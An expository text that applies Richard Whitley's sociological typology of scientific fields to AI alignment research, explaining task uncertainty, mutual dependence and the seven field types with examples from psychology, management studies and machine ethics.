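# Whitley's Typology of Scientific Fields Applied to AI Alignment

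## Whitley's theory of the sciences as reputational organisations

Whitley's typology of scientific fields is a theory in the sociology of science. It explains why researchers in some sciences produce a tightly connected body of knowledge, in which each result builds on earlier ones, while those in others produce loosely related studies or divide into rival schools. Whitley explains these differences by how researchers organise their work: how predictable it is, how much they need one another, and who controls the reputations on which careers depend. Richard Whitley, an organisational sociologist at Manchester Business School, published the theory in 1984 in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences*. Oxford University Press reissued the book in 2000 with a new introduction on management and business studies.

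Physicists and literary scholars all write papers, train doctoral students and sit on one another's committees, but they produce very different kinds of work. Whitley wanted to know how and why their fields differ. As Foss (2007) notes in *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?*, he drew on the contingency theory of organisations, which holds that no single form of organisation suits every task. A bolt manufacturer and a film studio, for example, divide and supervise work differently because their tasks differ. Whitley applied the same reasoning to the sciences and identified seven major types of field. In *Understanding differences*, a later retrospective on his career, he describes the study of scientific fields as the start of a long interest in why people organise the same kind of activity in different ways, which later took him to business schools in Britain and France.

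The title of Whitley's book distinguishes the intellectual organisation of the sciences from their social organisation. *Social organization of knowledge*, a reference entry on how people classify knowledge, gives the periodic table as an example of intellectual organisation, since it shows how chemists arrange what they know. Social organisation appears in universities, institutes and departments. The two need not coincide. Whitley's theory is about the relation between them, which probably varies from discipline to discipline.

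Sociologists still use the book. The University of Arizona's *Sociology of Science, Knowledge, and Innovation Comprehensive Exam Reading List* (2026) lists its introduction and first chapter among the foundations of the subject, alongside work by Robert Merton, Karl Mannheim and Pierre Bourdieu. Gläser (2018), in *Accounting for field-specific research practices in surveys*, calls it the only systematic framework so far for comparing scientific fields, though he also criticises it.

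AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Some work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or on their own with grants. They follow several research agendas, each with its own problem, assumptions and methods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise a system whose output people cannot easily check. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers and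 design safeguards meant to work even if it is. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or for tendencies such as deception, and some researchers train small misaligned models to study them. Agent foundations, the most mathematical agenda, concerns what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Because alignment researchers have such varied employers and starting points, it is not obvious who or what coordinates the field, which is the kind of question Whitley's theory addresses.

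### How reputation organises research

Whitley treats a science as a reputational organisation, a system of work in which people do research to win recognition from colleagues, and this recognition governs who gets jobs and resources.

Suppose a biochemist finds that an enzyme works faster in the presence of zinc. She sends a paper to a journal, where two or three other biochemists judge whether the experiment was competent and the finding new. After publication, other laboratories decide whether to use the result, and this judgement takes longer and matters more. They use what helps them write their own papers. If enough of them use her result, she gains a reputation. Hiring committees and grant panels, on which other biochemists sit, rely on that reputation when they hand out the posts, money and equipment that let her run the next experiment. She knows all this in advance, so she picks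 her next problem with those readers in mind. This last step makes the arrangement an organisation, because it fits her work in with other people's without anyone giving her an order.

Researchers who seek reputation from their colleagues also face two conflicting demands. Their work has to be new, because a paper that repeats what everyone knows earns no reputation, and new work is always somewhat unpredictable. But a paper so original that colleagues cannot judge or use it earns little reputation either. Fields differ a good deal in how much originality they tolerate and where they insist on conformity.

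An ordinary employer coordinates work by setting tasks, checking the results and paying for compliance. In analysing science as an institution, Summers distinguishes two overlapping structures: the work organisation, where scientists follow directives in exchange for the organisation's rewards, and the discipline, where they exchange information with colleagues. Most scientists belong to both. In a reputational organisation the discipline has more power, because the employer relies on the judgement of its members. A dean who cannot tell whether a biochemist's zinc result matters asks biochemists at other universities and bases the promotion decision on their answers.

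Medicine and law are closer to the sciences, because colleagues set the standards there too. But a medical board mostly certifies a surgeon's skills near the start of a career, and an operation doesn't need to be original. A doctorate also certifies skills, but it only allows a scientist to start competing for reputation. Colleagues judge each later paper afresh, and a scientist gains very little reputation by competently repeating a standard procedure, which is most of what a good surgeon does.

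Whitley discusses how research jobs grew in the nineteenth century and how employees eventually came to dominate intellectual work. A gentleman naturalist with a private income might have wanted his colleagues' admiration, but he could do research without it. Once research became a paid occupation, people needed their colleagues' recognition to continue doing it.

Rewards depend more on recognition in some fields than in others. In *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, a review of research on academic fields, Pfeffer (1993) reports that publications had more effect on pay in fields whose members largely agree on theory and method. Connections seem to matter more where members agree less. In those fields, grants from the US National Science Foundation depended more on whether an institution had someone on the advisory board, even after the researchers controlled for department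 size and quality. These findings are several decades old and describe statistical differences between whole disciplines, so they are weak evidence about any particular specialty. Still, they suggest that a field can have journals, referees and prizes while its members' reputations only partly determine who gets resources.

### When reputations control the work

Reputational control is researchers' power to decide, by awarding reputations, what work in their field counts as competent and important. *Characterising Information Systems in Australia* (Ridley, 2006) sets out Whitley's three conditions for a distinct scientific field. Scientific reputations must carry social prestige and "control critical rewards". Researchers must establish standards of research competence and skill. They must also have their own symbol system, a technical language that lets insiders communicate without ambiguity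 and excludes outsiders.

The condition about rewards matters because if a good reputation among colleagues brings no job and no money, researchers have to please whoever does provide them. The condition about competence matters because people who cannot say what skilled work looks like have no independent basis for awarding reputations, and must borrow one from a neighbouring science or from the public. Language matters because researchers who describe a problem in terms that any educated person can follow invite outsiders to judge the answer, and colleagues then lose their monopoly on judgement.

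Ridley checked these conditions against information systems, the academic study of how organisations use computers, and found each only partly in place. On rewards, researchers in the field had come to run their own journals, but outsiders decided on its national research grants for much of its development in Australia. On competence, scholars still disagreed about which methods were acceptable, though there were some signs of growing agreement. The field drew its language from several older disciplines with competing vocabularies.

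*The status of the information systems field* (Adam and Fitzgerald, 2000) gives figures that illustrate an open border. In 1994, only 17 per cent of authors in *MIS Quarterly*, a well-known information systems journal, came from the field, whereas economists made up 60 per cent of authors in the *American Economic Review*. More than a third of the *MIS Quarterly* authors were classed as "other" or could not be identified, so the true gap may be smaller, though it is probably still large.

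In management studies, researchers gradually gained control of their field. Ridley recounts from Whitley's own work that American business schools taught material from economics, mathematics and psychology until the late 1950s. The schools then produced enough people with doctorates in management to form a separate labour market, and could require a management doctorate and a scholarly reputation for academic posts. From then on, management researchers needed less approval from outside the field and more from each other. They did not have to discover a unifying theory of management first. Ridley notes that Whitley's conditions include neither theory nor an agreed list of topics, which is surprising because many accounts of what makes a discipline begin with those two things.

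### Task uncertainty

Whitley compares fields by two main properties, task uncertainty and mutual dependence, and splits each of them in half.

Technical task uncertainty is how unpredictable a field's methods are and how far its results are open to conflicting readings. Where it is low, students can learn established techniques in a formal course, and everyone can see whether work has succeeded. It is high in research on which people will accept a new computer system at work. Adam and Fitzgerald describe a 1990 review by Hiltz and Johnson of twelve earlier studies that had looked for reliable predictors of acceptance. The findings diverged on almost every variable, even simple ones such as the user's age and typing speed. Researchers could run a flawless thirteenth study and still be unable to say what the result meant, because it would agree with some of the twelve and contradict others.

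Strategic task uncertainty is how much researchers disagree about which problems matter and in what order to study them. For example, an ecologist with money for a single field season might study the decline of pollinators or carbon in the soil. Strategic uncertainty is high if her colleagues would disagree about which problem comes first and none of them could show the others to be wrong, and low if nearly all of them would name the same problem.

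Researchers can agree on how to produce sound results without agreeing on which problems matter, and the reverse is also possible. The two kinds of agreement are linked to some extent, since people who cannot agree on whether a result is sound will struggle to agree on what to do next. But in a 1982 passage that Pfeffer quotes, Whitley observed that the importance of results may stay vague and disputed even where the techniques are standard. In genome sequencing, for example, a competent laboratory can sequence almost any organism by routine methods, and other laboratories will trust the data, but there is no settled answer to which organisms deserve the effort. HIV vaccine research has the opposite problem. Researchers have agreed for decades that they want a vaccine, but candidates that looked promising in the laboratory have repeatedly failed in trials. A single scale from "soft" to "hard"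 science would have to put both fields somewhere in the middle and would miss this difference.

Uncertainty matters for organisation because people can only divide up and delegate work whose outcome they can roughly foresee. The more predictable the outcome, Whitley argued in the same 1982 paper, the more researchers can plan in advance, assign full-time roles and coordinate results through a hierarchy. Where outcomes are less predictable, researchers are less likely to set up programmes that direct work across several employers. Pfeffer's review offers some support. Scientists in fields with more agreement on theory and method wanted and used more graduate assistants, and in one study the level of agreement was the most important single influence on whether people worked alone, with one or two others, or in a larger group. (The studies measured agreement in general, so they cannot tell us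 which kind of uncertainty is responsible.)

### Mutual dependence

Mutual dependence is how much researchers rely on particular groups of colleagues to make competent contributions to the field's common goals. Functional dependence concerns what researchers must use from their colleagues' work, and strategic dependence concerns what they must persuade those colleagues of.

Functional dependence is how far researchers must use colleagues' results, techniques and concepts to make a contribution. A geneticist who reports a new disease variant has to locate it on the shared reference genome, name it by the accepted convention and compare it with variants other laboratories have deposited in public databases. If she skips any of this, other geneticists will not take the claim seriously, however good her laboratory work was. By contrast, Adam and Fitzgerald cite a 1991 survey in which information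 systems researchers reported that they virtually never relied on other researchers' frameworks, so they could evidently make a career without doing so.

Strategic dependence is the extent to which researchers must persuade colleagues that their problem and approach are important. An astronomer who needs three nights on a large telescope must convince a committee of other astronomers that her question deserves those nights more than theirs do. A mathematician who needs only paper and time can work for years on a problem nobody else cares about if she has a secure post.

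According to Gläser, researchers can become dependent on one another when they have consolidated their knowledge into clear theories and a standard language. They then tend to formulate similar problems, so each contribution bears directly on other people's work and researchers compete for priority. When problems come mainly from researchers' personal perspectives, two people seldom arrive at the same one and have little reason to follow each other's work closely. Money also creates dependence. Researchers who need an expensive instrument or rely on a single dominant funder have to persuade the same few people, whether or not they need one another's results.

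Functional and strategic dependence can also vary separately. A cell biologist may depend every day on other people's reagents, protocols and databases, but be able to apply for funding to a medical charity, two government agencies and a drug company. She must do the work the way her colleagues do it, but if one funder thinks her question dull she can try another. Her functional dependence is high and her strategic dependence low. A young social theorist is in the opposite position if his dissertation uses nobody else's data and no shared technique, and four professors control all the posts in his country. He can build his argument however he likes, but he will not get a job unless one of the four thinks his question is central. Researchers in the cell biologist's position share methods but pursue many different goals, while those in the theorist's position tend to gather around leaders.

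The seven types are combinations of these four properties, which are easier to define than to measure. Gläser argues that functional dependence and technical task uncertainty do not distinguish research practices finely enough and are hard to turn into survey questions, partly because scientists do not think about their work in these terms. He suggests asking instead about things closer to their daily experience: how far people in their field agree on what its concepts mean, how likely someone else is to formulate the same problem and solve it first, and whether different people could carry out the separate steps of a project. He says these questions are not ready for a standardised survey, but they give a fair idea of what an observer should look for.

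### The difference from Kuhn

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives a better-known account of how sciences develop than Whitley's. It holds that a mature science has a paradigm, an achievement so widely accepted that it supplies the whole community with model problems and solutions. Researchers then do "normal science", working out puzzles inside the paradigm, until new observations force them to rebuild their theory. A paradigm counts as a sign of maturity because researchers can use it to choose problems and decide how to approach them. On this view, a field without one is "pre-paradigmatic", or not yet mature. Writers on information systems have applied that label to their own field more than once.

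Whitley asks who coordinates whom, and by what means. Ridley explains that Kuhn's normal science fits only one category in Whitley's scheme, the highly professionalised field with predictable tasks, routine procedures and a developed division of labour. The other categories are also stable. People in a field with uncertain tasks and little mutual dependence may work in the same way for generations if employers, funders and audiences keep rewarding them for it, and they don't have to converge as their field develops. Information systems fits this description fairly well. Adam and Fitzgerald date its origins to 1958, and about forty years later they found that its researchers were opening new debates faster than they settled old ones.

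In *Can the field of MIS be disciplined?* (1989), Claude Banville and Maurice Landry argued that most models of information systems research rested on a "monistic view of science", the assumption that there is one proper way for a science to be, and they drew on Whitley for an alternative. *Paradigm lost. paradigm gained*, a rejoinder from about 25 years later, calls their article the canonical case against applying Kuhn to the field but interprets it differently. Whitley's alternative may work whether or not Banville and Landry were fair to Kuhn.

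Pfeffer is the more serious opponent because he accepts that agreement in a field comes from social practices as well as from the subject matter. But he insists that some agreement is necessary, though not sufficient, for knowledge to advance systematically, and that researchers who prize diversity of theory and method face real disadvantages as a result. Journals in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60 per cent or more of the papers they received, against 20 per cent or less in anthropology, sociology, psychology and political science. Physical scientists also received far more research money than social scientists, even after allowing for the size and quality of departments.

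Most of this evidence is compatible with Whitley's theory. It shows that researchers who agree with one another compete better for resources and publish more easily, roughly as one would expect from a theory of work organisation. It does not show that fields tend towards agreement over time. The claim about knowledge does conflict with a plural view of science, but its strength depends on what "advance" means. If it means the steady accumulation of a single body of theory, agreement is almost part of the definition. If a field can also advance by producing several partial accounts, each useful to a different audience, then Pfeffer has shown that disagreement makes it harder to win resources and publish, but has left open whether it is a defect.

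In Whitley's theory, whether alignment researchers converge would depend on whether their methods become more reliable, how much they come to need one another's results, who funds them, and whose opinion the funders trust. The theory gives no reason to assume that they will converge, unlike the term "pre-paradigmatic", which some alignment researchers use for their field. In Kuhn's sense, that term implies a prediction, or at least a hope, that a paradigm will replace the present variety of agendas.

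## The seven types of field and the conditions that produce them

Whitley counts each of his four properties as either high or low, which gives sixteen combinations. He argues that only seven are stable, and these are his seven types of field. (*Management research* (Engwall, 1995) credits him with nine types, but nine is the number of combinations he rejects.) A type describes a field at a particular time and place. Whitley examines how researchers in the same field organise their work differently under different historical circumstances, so psychology may belong to one type in one country and to a different type in another country or fifty years later.

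### Why nine combinations fail

The most important conflict is between high functional dependence and high technical uncertainty. Researchers cannot build on colleagues' results if they interpret those results differently. Suppose neuroscientists could publish on memory only by extending one another's brain scans, but half of them thought a bright region showed a memory being stored and the other half thought it showed mental effort. A laboratory that built on an earlier scan would convince only those who already shared its interpretation. Eventually the neuroscientists would either agree on how to interpret scans, which lowers technical uncertainty, or stop relying on each other's scans, which lowers functional dependence. This conflict rules out four combinations, because it arises whatever the values of the two strategic properties.

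Low functional dependence and low technical uncertainty do not last together either, which rules out another four combinations. When techniques are standard and everyone interprets results the same way, researchers can use a colleague's result immediately, and ignoring it is risky. A chemist who does not follow other people's work may spend a year making a compound that already exists. Since only new work earns a reputation, competition pushes researchers to use one another's results.

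Eight combinations remain, and in all of them functional dependence is high exactly when technical uncertainty is low. One of the eight is still unstable. In it, researchers agree on which problems matter, even though they cannot agree on how to read results, do not need each other's work and do not have to persuade anyone. It is hard to see what would maintain that agreement, since they have no reliable shared method that makes the next problems obvious and no powerful committee that imposes priorities. People would drift towards whatever interested them, strategic uncertainty would rise, and the field would become a fragmented adhocracy.

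These arguments are about what can last, so a field could still pass through one of the nine combinations, and they don't establish how quickly it must leave. The argument also seems stronger for results than for techniques. Brain-imaging researchers can all use the same analysis software while disagreeing about what the images mean, and to that extent they combine dependence with uncertainty. Shared tools should make their readings more alike over time, but this could take decades.

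*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build moral reasoning into machines, scores its field high on all four properties but classifies it as a polycentric oligarchy, a type with low functional dependence. By Whitley's stability argument, a field that scored high on all four would be one of the unstable cases. If he is right, either one of the scores or the label is wrong.

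The derivation also makes one of the four properties redundant. Technical uncertainty and functional dependence always take opposite values in the seven types, so an observer who can measure only one can infer the other. This pairing also means that Gläser's complaint about how hard both are to measure applies to every type.

Keeping the strategic properties separate has better support. In a master's thesis, Wiarda (2019) applied more than fifty indicators to 436,074 publications from eight fields and found that the two halves of mutual dependence could differ greatly from each other, as could the two halves of task uncertainty.

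### The seven types

| Type | Technical uncertainty | Strategic uncertainty | Functional dependence | Strategic dependence | Whitley's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented adhocracy | High | High | Low | Low | Management studies, British sociology |
| Polycentric oligarchy | High | High | Low | High | German psychology before 1933, British social anthropology |
| Partitioned bureaucracy | High | Low | Low | High | Economics in Britain and the United States |
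| Professional adhocracy | Low | High | High | Low | Biomedical science, engineering, artificial intelligence |
| Polycentric profession | Low | High | High | High | Experimental physiology, mathematics in continental Europe |
| Technologically integrated bureaucracy | Low | Low | High | Low | Twentieth-century chemistry |
| Conceptually integrated bureaucracy | Low | Low | High | High | Physics since 1945 |

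Several of the names reflect how researchers organise their work. In organisation theory, an "adhocracy" is an organisation whose members regroup around projects instead of following fixed procedures. Whitley uses the word for fields where researchers disagree about priorities and do not have to persuade one another. Where they disagree but do have to persuade one another, several leaders each gather a following, so the field is "polycentric". All three "bureaucracies" have low strategic uncertainty. Their researchers agree on priorities, so they can plan and divide up work in advance.

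Physicists after 1945 come closest to the popular picture of a unified science. A particle physicist needs an accelerator that only a few laboratories can afford, and so must convince other physicists that the experiment matters. Physicists also share a general theory, which lets them compare the importance of problems across specialisms. Chemists rely on one another's results just as heavily, but they can usually fit the instruments they need into one laboratory and have less need to win over the whole discipline. They coordinate their work mostly through their equipment and standard procedures.

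In *What characterizes LIS as a fragmenting discipline?*, Vakkari (2024) argues, mainly on conceptual grounds, that information retrieval is a technologically integrated bureaucracy inside library and information science (LIS), a discipline that is otherwise largely a fragmented adhocracy. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, work with a shared test collection of documents, search requests and stored judgements about which documents are relevant to which request. They run each new algorithm on the collection and compare its performance with that of earlier algorithms. This shared equipment lets everyone understand the results and know roughly what a worthwhile next paper would be, but researchers tend to study only the problems it lets them study. Whitley remarked that a specialism can differ from its parent discipline in this way.

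Economics is unusual because economists in Britain and the United States learn the same mathematical theory and largely agree on what a good theoretical problem looks like, but their evidence about real economies can be interpreted in conflicting ways. If a study of wages contradicts the theory, an economist can often blame the data or an omitted variable. Whitley calls the field partitioned because economists keep the theoretical core separate from applied work, so doubts about evidence rarely affect the core. Economics has become much more empirical since the 1980s, so this classification may be out of date.

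In a polycentric profession, researchers share reliable methods but form schools. Mathematicians in continental Europe could agree on whether a proof was valid and needed one another's theorems, but a small number of professors had great influence over posts and disagreed about which mathematics was worth doing. Wiarda, by contrast, found low strategic dependence in applied mathematics and tentatively suggested that applied mathematicians don't need to mobilise resources as researchers in the "big sciences" do. Neither group needs equipment like a particle accelerator, so if both placings are right, the difference probably comes from who controlled the jobs, and subject matter alone does not determine a field's type.

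In a professional adhocracy, researchers share skills but pursue many goals. Whitley classed artificial intelligence as one, along with biomedical science and engineering. He was writing in the early 1980s, when AI researchers shared programming languages and techniques but applied them to problems as different as computer vision, theorem proving and expert systems (programs that imitated a specialist's judgement by following hand-written rules). The classification was debatable even then, because researchers disagreed about how much it proved if a program worked on a few chosen examples. It is also weak evidence about alignment today, because AI researchers have since changed most of their methods, and alignment researchers may organise their work differently from other AI researchers, much as Vakkari argues that information retrieval researchers differ from the rest of their discipline.

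### Fragmented adhocracy and polycentric oligarchy

Researchers in fragmented adhocracies and polycentric oligarchies disagree about methods and priorities, and can do acceptable work without using one another's results. The only condition that differs between the two types is strategic dependence. A researcher in a polycentric oligarchy needs the approval of one of a few leaders, while a researcher in a fragmented adhocracy doesn't need the approval of any particular group of colleagues. Most of the other differences between the types follow from this one.

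Researchers in a fragmented adhocracy have little reason to join a school and stay in it. Ridley describes them as making diffuse contributions to fluid goals under largely local pressures, and as working alone or in flat groups without a clear division of tasks. Standards for good research may vary between universities. Outsiders can follow and join the discussion because researchers tend not to have a technical language that excludes them. Some researchers become famous, but fame does not let them lead the field, because they cannot stop a stranger at another university from getting a job.

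In a polycentric oligarchy, each leader controls posts, training, publication or money, and younger researchers have to satisfy one of these leaders. They learn that leader's methods and take their problems from his or her programme. Members of a school may therefore agree quite closely, even though researchers across the field agree on very little.

Whitley distinguishes the scope of conflict in a field, meaning how much researchers disagree about, from its intensity. The two types differ in intensity, but scope is wide in both because methods and priorities are uncertain, so researchers can dispute almost anything, including what the field is for. Suppose two sociologists disagree about whether a questionnaire can measure trust. In a fragmented adhocracy, each can publish in a journal that suits them and ignore the other without losing anything. If the same disagreement will affect which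 of them gets a professorship and trains the next generation, they have good reason to attack each other in print.

Control in both types is personal, with little use of formal, impersonal rules. A referee in chemistry can judge a stranger's paper by checking the measurements against accepted standards. Where people don't agree on standards, they rely on knowing the author, or on knowing someone who does. In a fragmented adhocracy these contacts are loose and local, such as a head of department or a friendly editor. In a polycentric oligarchy the main contact is the leader, who supervises the students, judges their work and recommends them for posts.

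The two types are easy to confuse in practice because both can produce groups that ignore each other. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes a polycentric oligarchy as several independent clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with clusters that hold different views. It identifies three possible clusters in its own field: researchers who study norms among interacting software agents, researchers who translate ethical theories into logic, and researchers who use machine learning. But Vakkari reports that Stephan Fuchs, a sociologist who built on Whitley's work, expected something very similar of fragmented adhocracies. Fuchs argued that high uncertainty and low dependence make fields split into self-contained specialisms whose literatures barely interact, so new ideas seldom spread between them.

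An observer therefore cannot identify a field's type from isolation alone. They also have to find out whether researchers need a particular leader's approval to get a job or a grant, and whether the leaders compete for the same posts and money, neither of which a citation map would show.

### What moves a field from one type to another

Whitley explains the four properties by three conditions in a field's surroundings: how much autonomy its researchers have in setting standards, how concentrated control over the means of research is, and how many different audiences researchers can appeal to.

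Greater autonomy tends to lower technical uncertainty and raise mutual dependence. Researchers who set their own standards of competence can require everyone to use the same methods and terms, and refuse recognition to those who don't. Results then become easier to compare and build on. Researchers also depend more on each other's approval, because outsiders' praise no longer helps them much. If outsiders set the standards, they can steer the work in the direction they prefer. Ridley cites Rudy Hirschheim and Heinz Klein's argument that academics from other disciplines controlled rewards and punishments in information systems, and pushed its research to become more theoretical and so less relevant to practitioners.

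A field can have autonomy over its methods without having autonomy over its priorities. Toxicologists decide among themselves what counts as a sound test of a chemical, but a regulator may decide which chemicals they test. Their results can be reliable and cumulative even though their reputations with each other have little influence on what they study next. Researchers need some say over which problems count as important to lower strategic uncertainty themselves.

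Concentration of control is the degree to which a few people or organisations decide who gets the jobs, money, equipment and publication outlets that research needs. More concentration raises strategic dependence, because a researcher turned down by one funder has few others to try. Governments often have this effect when they centralise research money in a few programmes with clear rules.

Concentration usually lowers strategic uncertainty as well, since the same few people judge everyone's proposals by the same priorities. But the effect depends largely on whether those people control the whole field or only parts of it. If one national council pays for nearly all the research in a field, researchers across the country face a single set of priorities. If twenty professors each fully control their own institute, every junior researcher is still highly dependent on someone, but the field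 has up to twenty sets of priorities. This second arrangement favours schools and explains how strategic dependence and strategic uncertainty can both be high.

Researchers who depend on a single funding council may all propose work on its favourite topic while privately thinking that other problems matter more. Their published work would suggest low strategic uncertainty, but this apparent agreement might disappear within a few years if the council changed its mind or a second funder appeared.

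Money has less effect on technical uncertainty. A funder can decide which experiments people run, but cannot make an ambiguous result clear by decree. A dominant funder could therefore turn a fragmented adhocracy into a polycentric oligarchy by backing a few leaders, or push it towards a partitioned bureaucracy by imposing one set of priorities. It could not make the field resemble physics unless researchers also found methods whose results they interpreted in the same way. Paying for shared instruments or data sets might help them find such methods, but only if the obstacle was a lack of common measurements.

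The third condition is the number and variety of audiences, the groups whose approval earns a researcher reputation or resources. More audiences lower strategic dependence, because a researcher rejected by one can turn to another. They also raise strategic uncertainty, because each audience cares about different problems. A historian can write for other historians, general readers or a government inquiry, and the three will disagree about what she should write next. Audiences may also judge competence differently. Other historians will check her archival sources, while general readers mostly want a convincing story. If both kinds of approval help her career, historians will find it harder to enforce a single standard, which keeps technical uncertainty high and functional dependence low.

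This effect is weaker where some audiences matter much more than others. A physicist may have many popular readers, but they give her little independence if universities promote physicists only on the judgement of other physicists. The conditions can also offset one another. A field with one dominant funder may still have low strategic dependence if companies are eager to hire the people that funder rejects.

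### German psychology before 1933

Psychology in Germany had few professorships before 1933, and most of them were in faculties of philosophy. Young psychologists needed a professor's support for the second thesis that qualified them to teach at a university, and then usually lectured for years on little pay while hoping for a professorship. The professor normally ran the institute and its laboratory, and sometimes a journal. Wilhelm Wundt opened his laboratory at Leipzig in 1879 and soon started a journal for its work. The Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive organised wholes and do not assemble them from separate sensations, founded their own journal in 1921. Strategic dependence was high, but each researcher depended more on a particular professor than on the profession as a whole.

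A dispute over how to study thinking shows how uncertain the methods were. At Würzburg, students of Oswald Külpe, a former assistant of Wundt, gave trained observers a problem and asked them to describe what had passed through their minds. The observers reported thoughts without any mental image. In 1907 Wundt attacked these studies as sham experiments, arguing that people cannot observe their own thinking while they are doing it and that nobody could repeat the observations under controlled conditions. Karl Bühler, one of the Würzburg psychologists, published a reply. More experiments of the same kind could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether such experiments counted as evidence.

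They disagreed just as much about the aims of psychology. Felix Krueger, Wundt's successor at Leipzig, led a school that studied wholes, as the Gestalt psychologists in Berlin did, but he gave feeling a central place and criticised the Berlin group. The two schools had separate institutes, students and journals, so their leaders had more to gain from stressing their differences, even though an outsider might have seen the schools as natural allies.

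The psychologists also had limited autonomy. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a public statement against giving chairs of philosophy to experimental psychologists. The only chairs most psychologists could hope for were in philosophy, so they had to justify their work to people who did not accept its methods, and they could hardly impose a common standard of competence on one another. The field fits a polycentric oligarchy well, with its strong leaders, loyal schools, and bitter conflict over fundamentals. The date in Whitley's example, 1933, is when the Nazi government began to remove Jewish professors, including Max Wertheimer at Frankfurt and William Stern at Hamburg, and their schools lost leaders who were hard to replace.

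### Management studies

Management researchers had equally uncertain methods and goals, but nobody had comparable power over their careers. Whitley (1984) examined the reasons for this state and its consequences in *The Fragmented State of Management Studies*. *The evolution of management as an interdisciplinary field*, a 2012 review, recounts his later description of management researchers as following unconnected standards, goals and techniques and interpreting results in several ways. According to Ridley, researchers in accounting, marketing, strategy, operations research and other branches of management have each had to debate which intellectual tradition and methods to adopt.

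The three outside conditions explain much of this. Management researchers gained autonomy once business schools could require doctorates in management, which made them more dependent on each other. But control over jobs stayed dispersed among a large number of business schools, many of which earn much of their income from teaching. Audiences also stayed varied. *Refining common sense* (1994) describes a shifting community of academics, consultants and occasionally practitioners who study many different, often disconnected problems. A professor whose theory doesn't interest other academics can still sell it to managers, and the business school may welcome this. The field's greater autonomy therefore reduced its fragmentation but, in Whitley's view, did not change its type. Engwall's later study of references in Scandinavian management research also found low but increasing integration.

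A contemporary account, Astley's (1985) *Administrative science as socially constructed truth*, fits less neatly. Astley agreed that management researchers were diverging, but also described intense competition between rival paradigms, whose advocates tried to persuade others that their vocabulary was superior. Whitley expects wide disagreement in a fragmented adhocracy, but intense competition sounds more like German psychology.

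The two accounts are compatible if the advocates were competing mainly for attention. A management theorist who lost the argument could move to another business school or write for another journal, whereas a young psychologist who lost the support of his professor in Leipzig might never get a chair. But if a handful of schools and journals decided most of the good careers in management research, researchers had less freedom than one would expect from the number of business schools, and at least the upper part of the field was closer to a polycentric oligarchy.

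## How fields have been assigned to types, and how reliable the method is

Whitley assigned fields to types mainly by interpreting histories and earlier sociological studies, without a formula for scoring them. Later writers have had to decide for themselves what to count or whom to ask. Some have relied on argument, as Banville and Landry did when they concluded in 1989 that information systems was a fragmented adhocracy. Others have counted references or interviewed researchers. Each kind of evidence bears on different properties, so two studies can use the same label without having tested the same thing.

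### References in management research

Engwall made one of the few attempts to check a field's placement against data. To find out whether management research was as poorly integrated as Whitley claimed, he examined every reference in the first eight volumes of the *Scandinavian Journal of Management*, along with the most important references from Swedish doctoral dissertations in business administration defended before the end of 1985. The same books and articles should recur often in these references if researchers draw on a common body of work, and seldom if they work on unrelated problems.

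The result supported Whitley. Management studies were less integrated than mathematics, chemistry, economics and even the history of science. The Scandinavians shared some reading, mostly in organisation theory and especially by American writers, so researchers in Sweden and Oslo could have much in common without using each other's findings.

This evidence covers only part of what makes a field a fragmented adhocracy. Shared references are some evidence of functional dependence, though people also cite famous books out of courtesy. They are weak evidence of strategic dependence, the only property that separates a fragmented adhocracy from a polycentric oligarchy, where the students of rival professors would also cite different works. The comparison with economics is awkward too, because Whitley gives economics and management the same low functional dependence. If economists share more references,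 it is probably because they agree more on theory and on which problems matter, so reference counts seem to mix several properties.

### Machine ethics

*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a review of 49 papers describing 48 systems, seems to be the closest published application of Whitley's typology to AI alignment. In a short passage near the end, Suzanne Tolmeijer and her colleagues rated machine ethics on Whitley's four properties. They rated technical uncertainty high because researchers use varied methods and interpret results differently, and strategic uncertainty high because some researchers care most about theory and others about working systems. They also rated strategic dependence high, because people who disagree about topics must rely on their peers for validation. They rated functional dependence medium, because anyone with a computer can contribute but contributors depend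 heavily on other people's results. Even so, they summed up the field as scoring high on all four properties.

Whitley's table has no medium values. If medium counts as low, the field is a polycentric oligarchy, as Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded. If it counts as high, the field has one of the combinations that Whitley considers unstable. The findings of Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that it should count as low, because researchers could hardly depend much on results they could neither reproduce nor compare. The field had no benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement on what a correct output would be. Researchers rarely released their code, and more than half of the papers evaluated their system informally or not at all.

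The rating for strategic dependence is more doubtful, and the label depends on it. Disagreement about topics is strategic uncertainty. It does not show that researchers need one another's approval, since management researchers also disagree about topics and Whitley thinks they depend on one another very little. If machine ethicists could not get posts, grants or publications without the support of particular colleagues, that would be evidence of high strategic dependence. The survey does not show this, and the remark about needing only a computer suggests the opposite, because people with cheap equipment have fewer committees to persuade. On this evidence, machine ethics could just as easily be a fragmented adhocracy.

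The clusters of like-minded scholars don't show which type the field belongs to, since isolated groups occur in both types. Tolmeijer and colleagues detected the clusters only "at first glance" and illustrated each with two or three papers. They were much more careful when they classified individual systems. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged which ethical theory each system used, and the team sent a draft to 45 of the systems' creators, of whom 18 replied and 12 suggested changes. The team could also have asked these creators which people's approval had mattered to their careers. The answers would have been better evidence of the field's type than the clusters.

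### Whether the four properties can be measured

*Scientific fields as epistemic regimes* (Gläser, Laudel and colleagues, 2018) explains in more detail why Gläser finds Whitley's properties too coarse and hard to measure. Three of the four properties describe relations between researchers, and only technical uncertainty describes the research itself. Broad properties keep the number of types manageable, but they hide differences that affect how people work.

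Gläser and colleagues compared four fields, mostly through interviews with professors and early-career researchers. Experimental atomic physicists and plant biologists both have to follow their colleagues' work closely, but for different reasons. The physicists share a mathematical theory that new results often change. They can study the same atoms as their colleagues, though, because one kind of atom supports many different experiments. A plant biologist may spend three years on the function of one gene. If another laboratory publishes the function first, she has to abandon the gene, so she tries to choose one that nobody else is studying.

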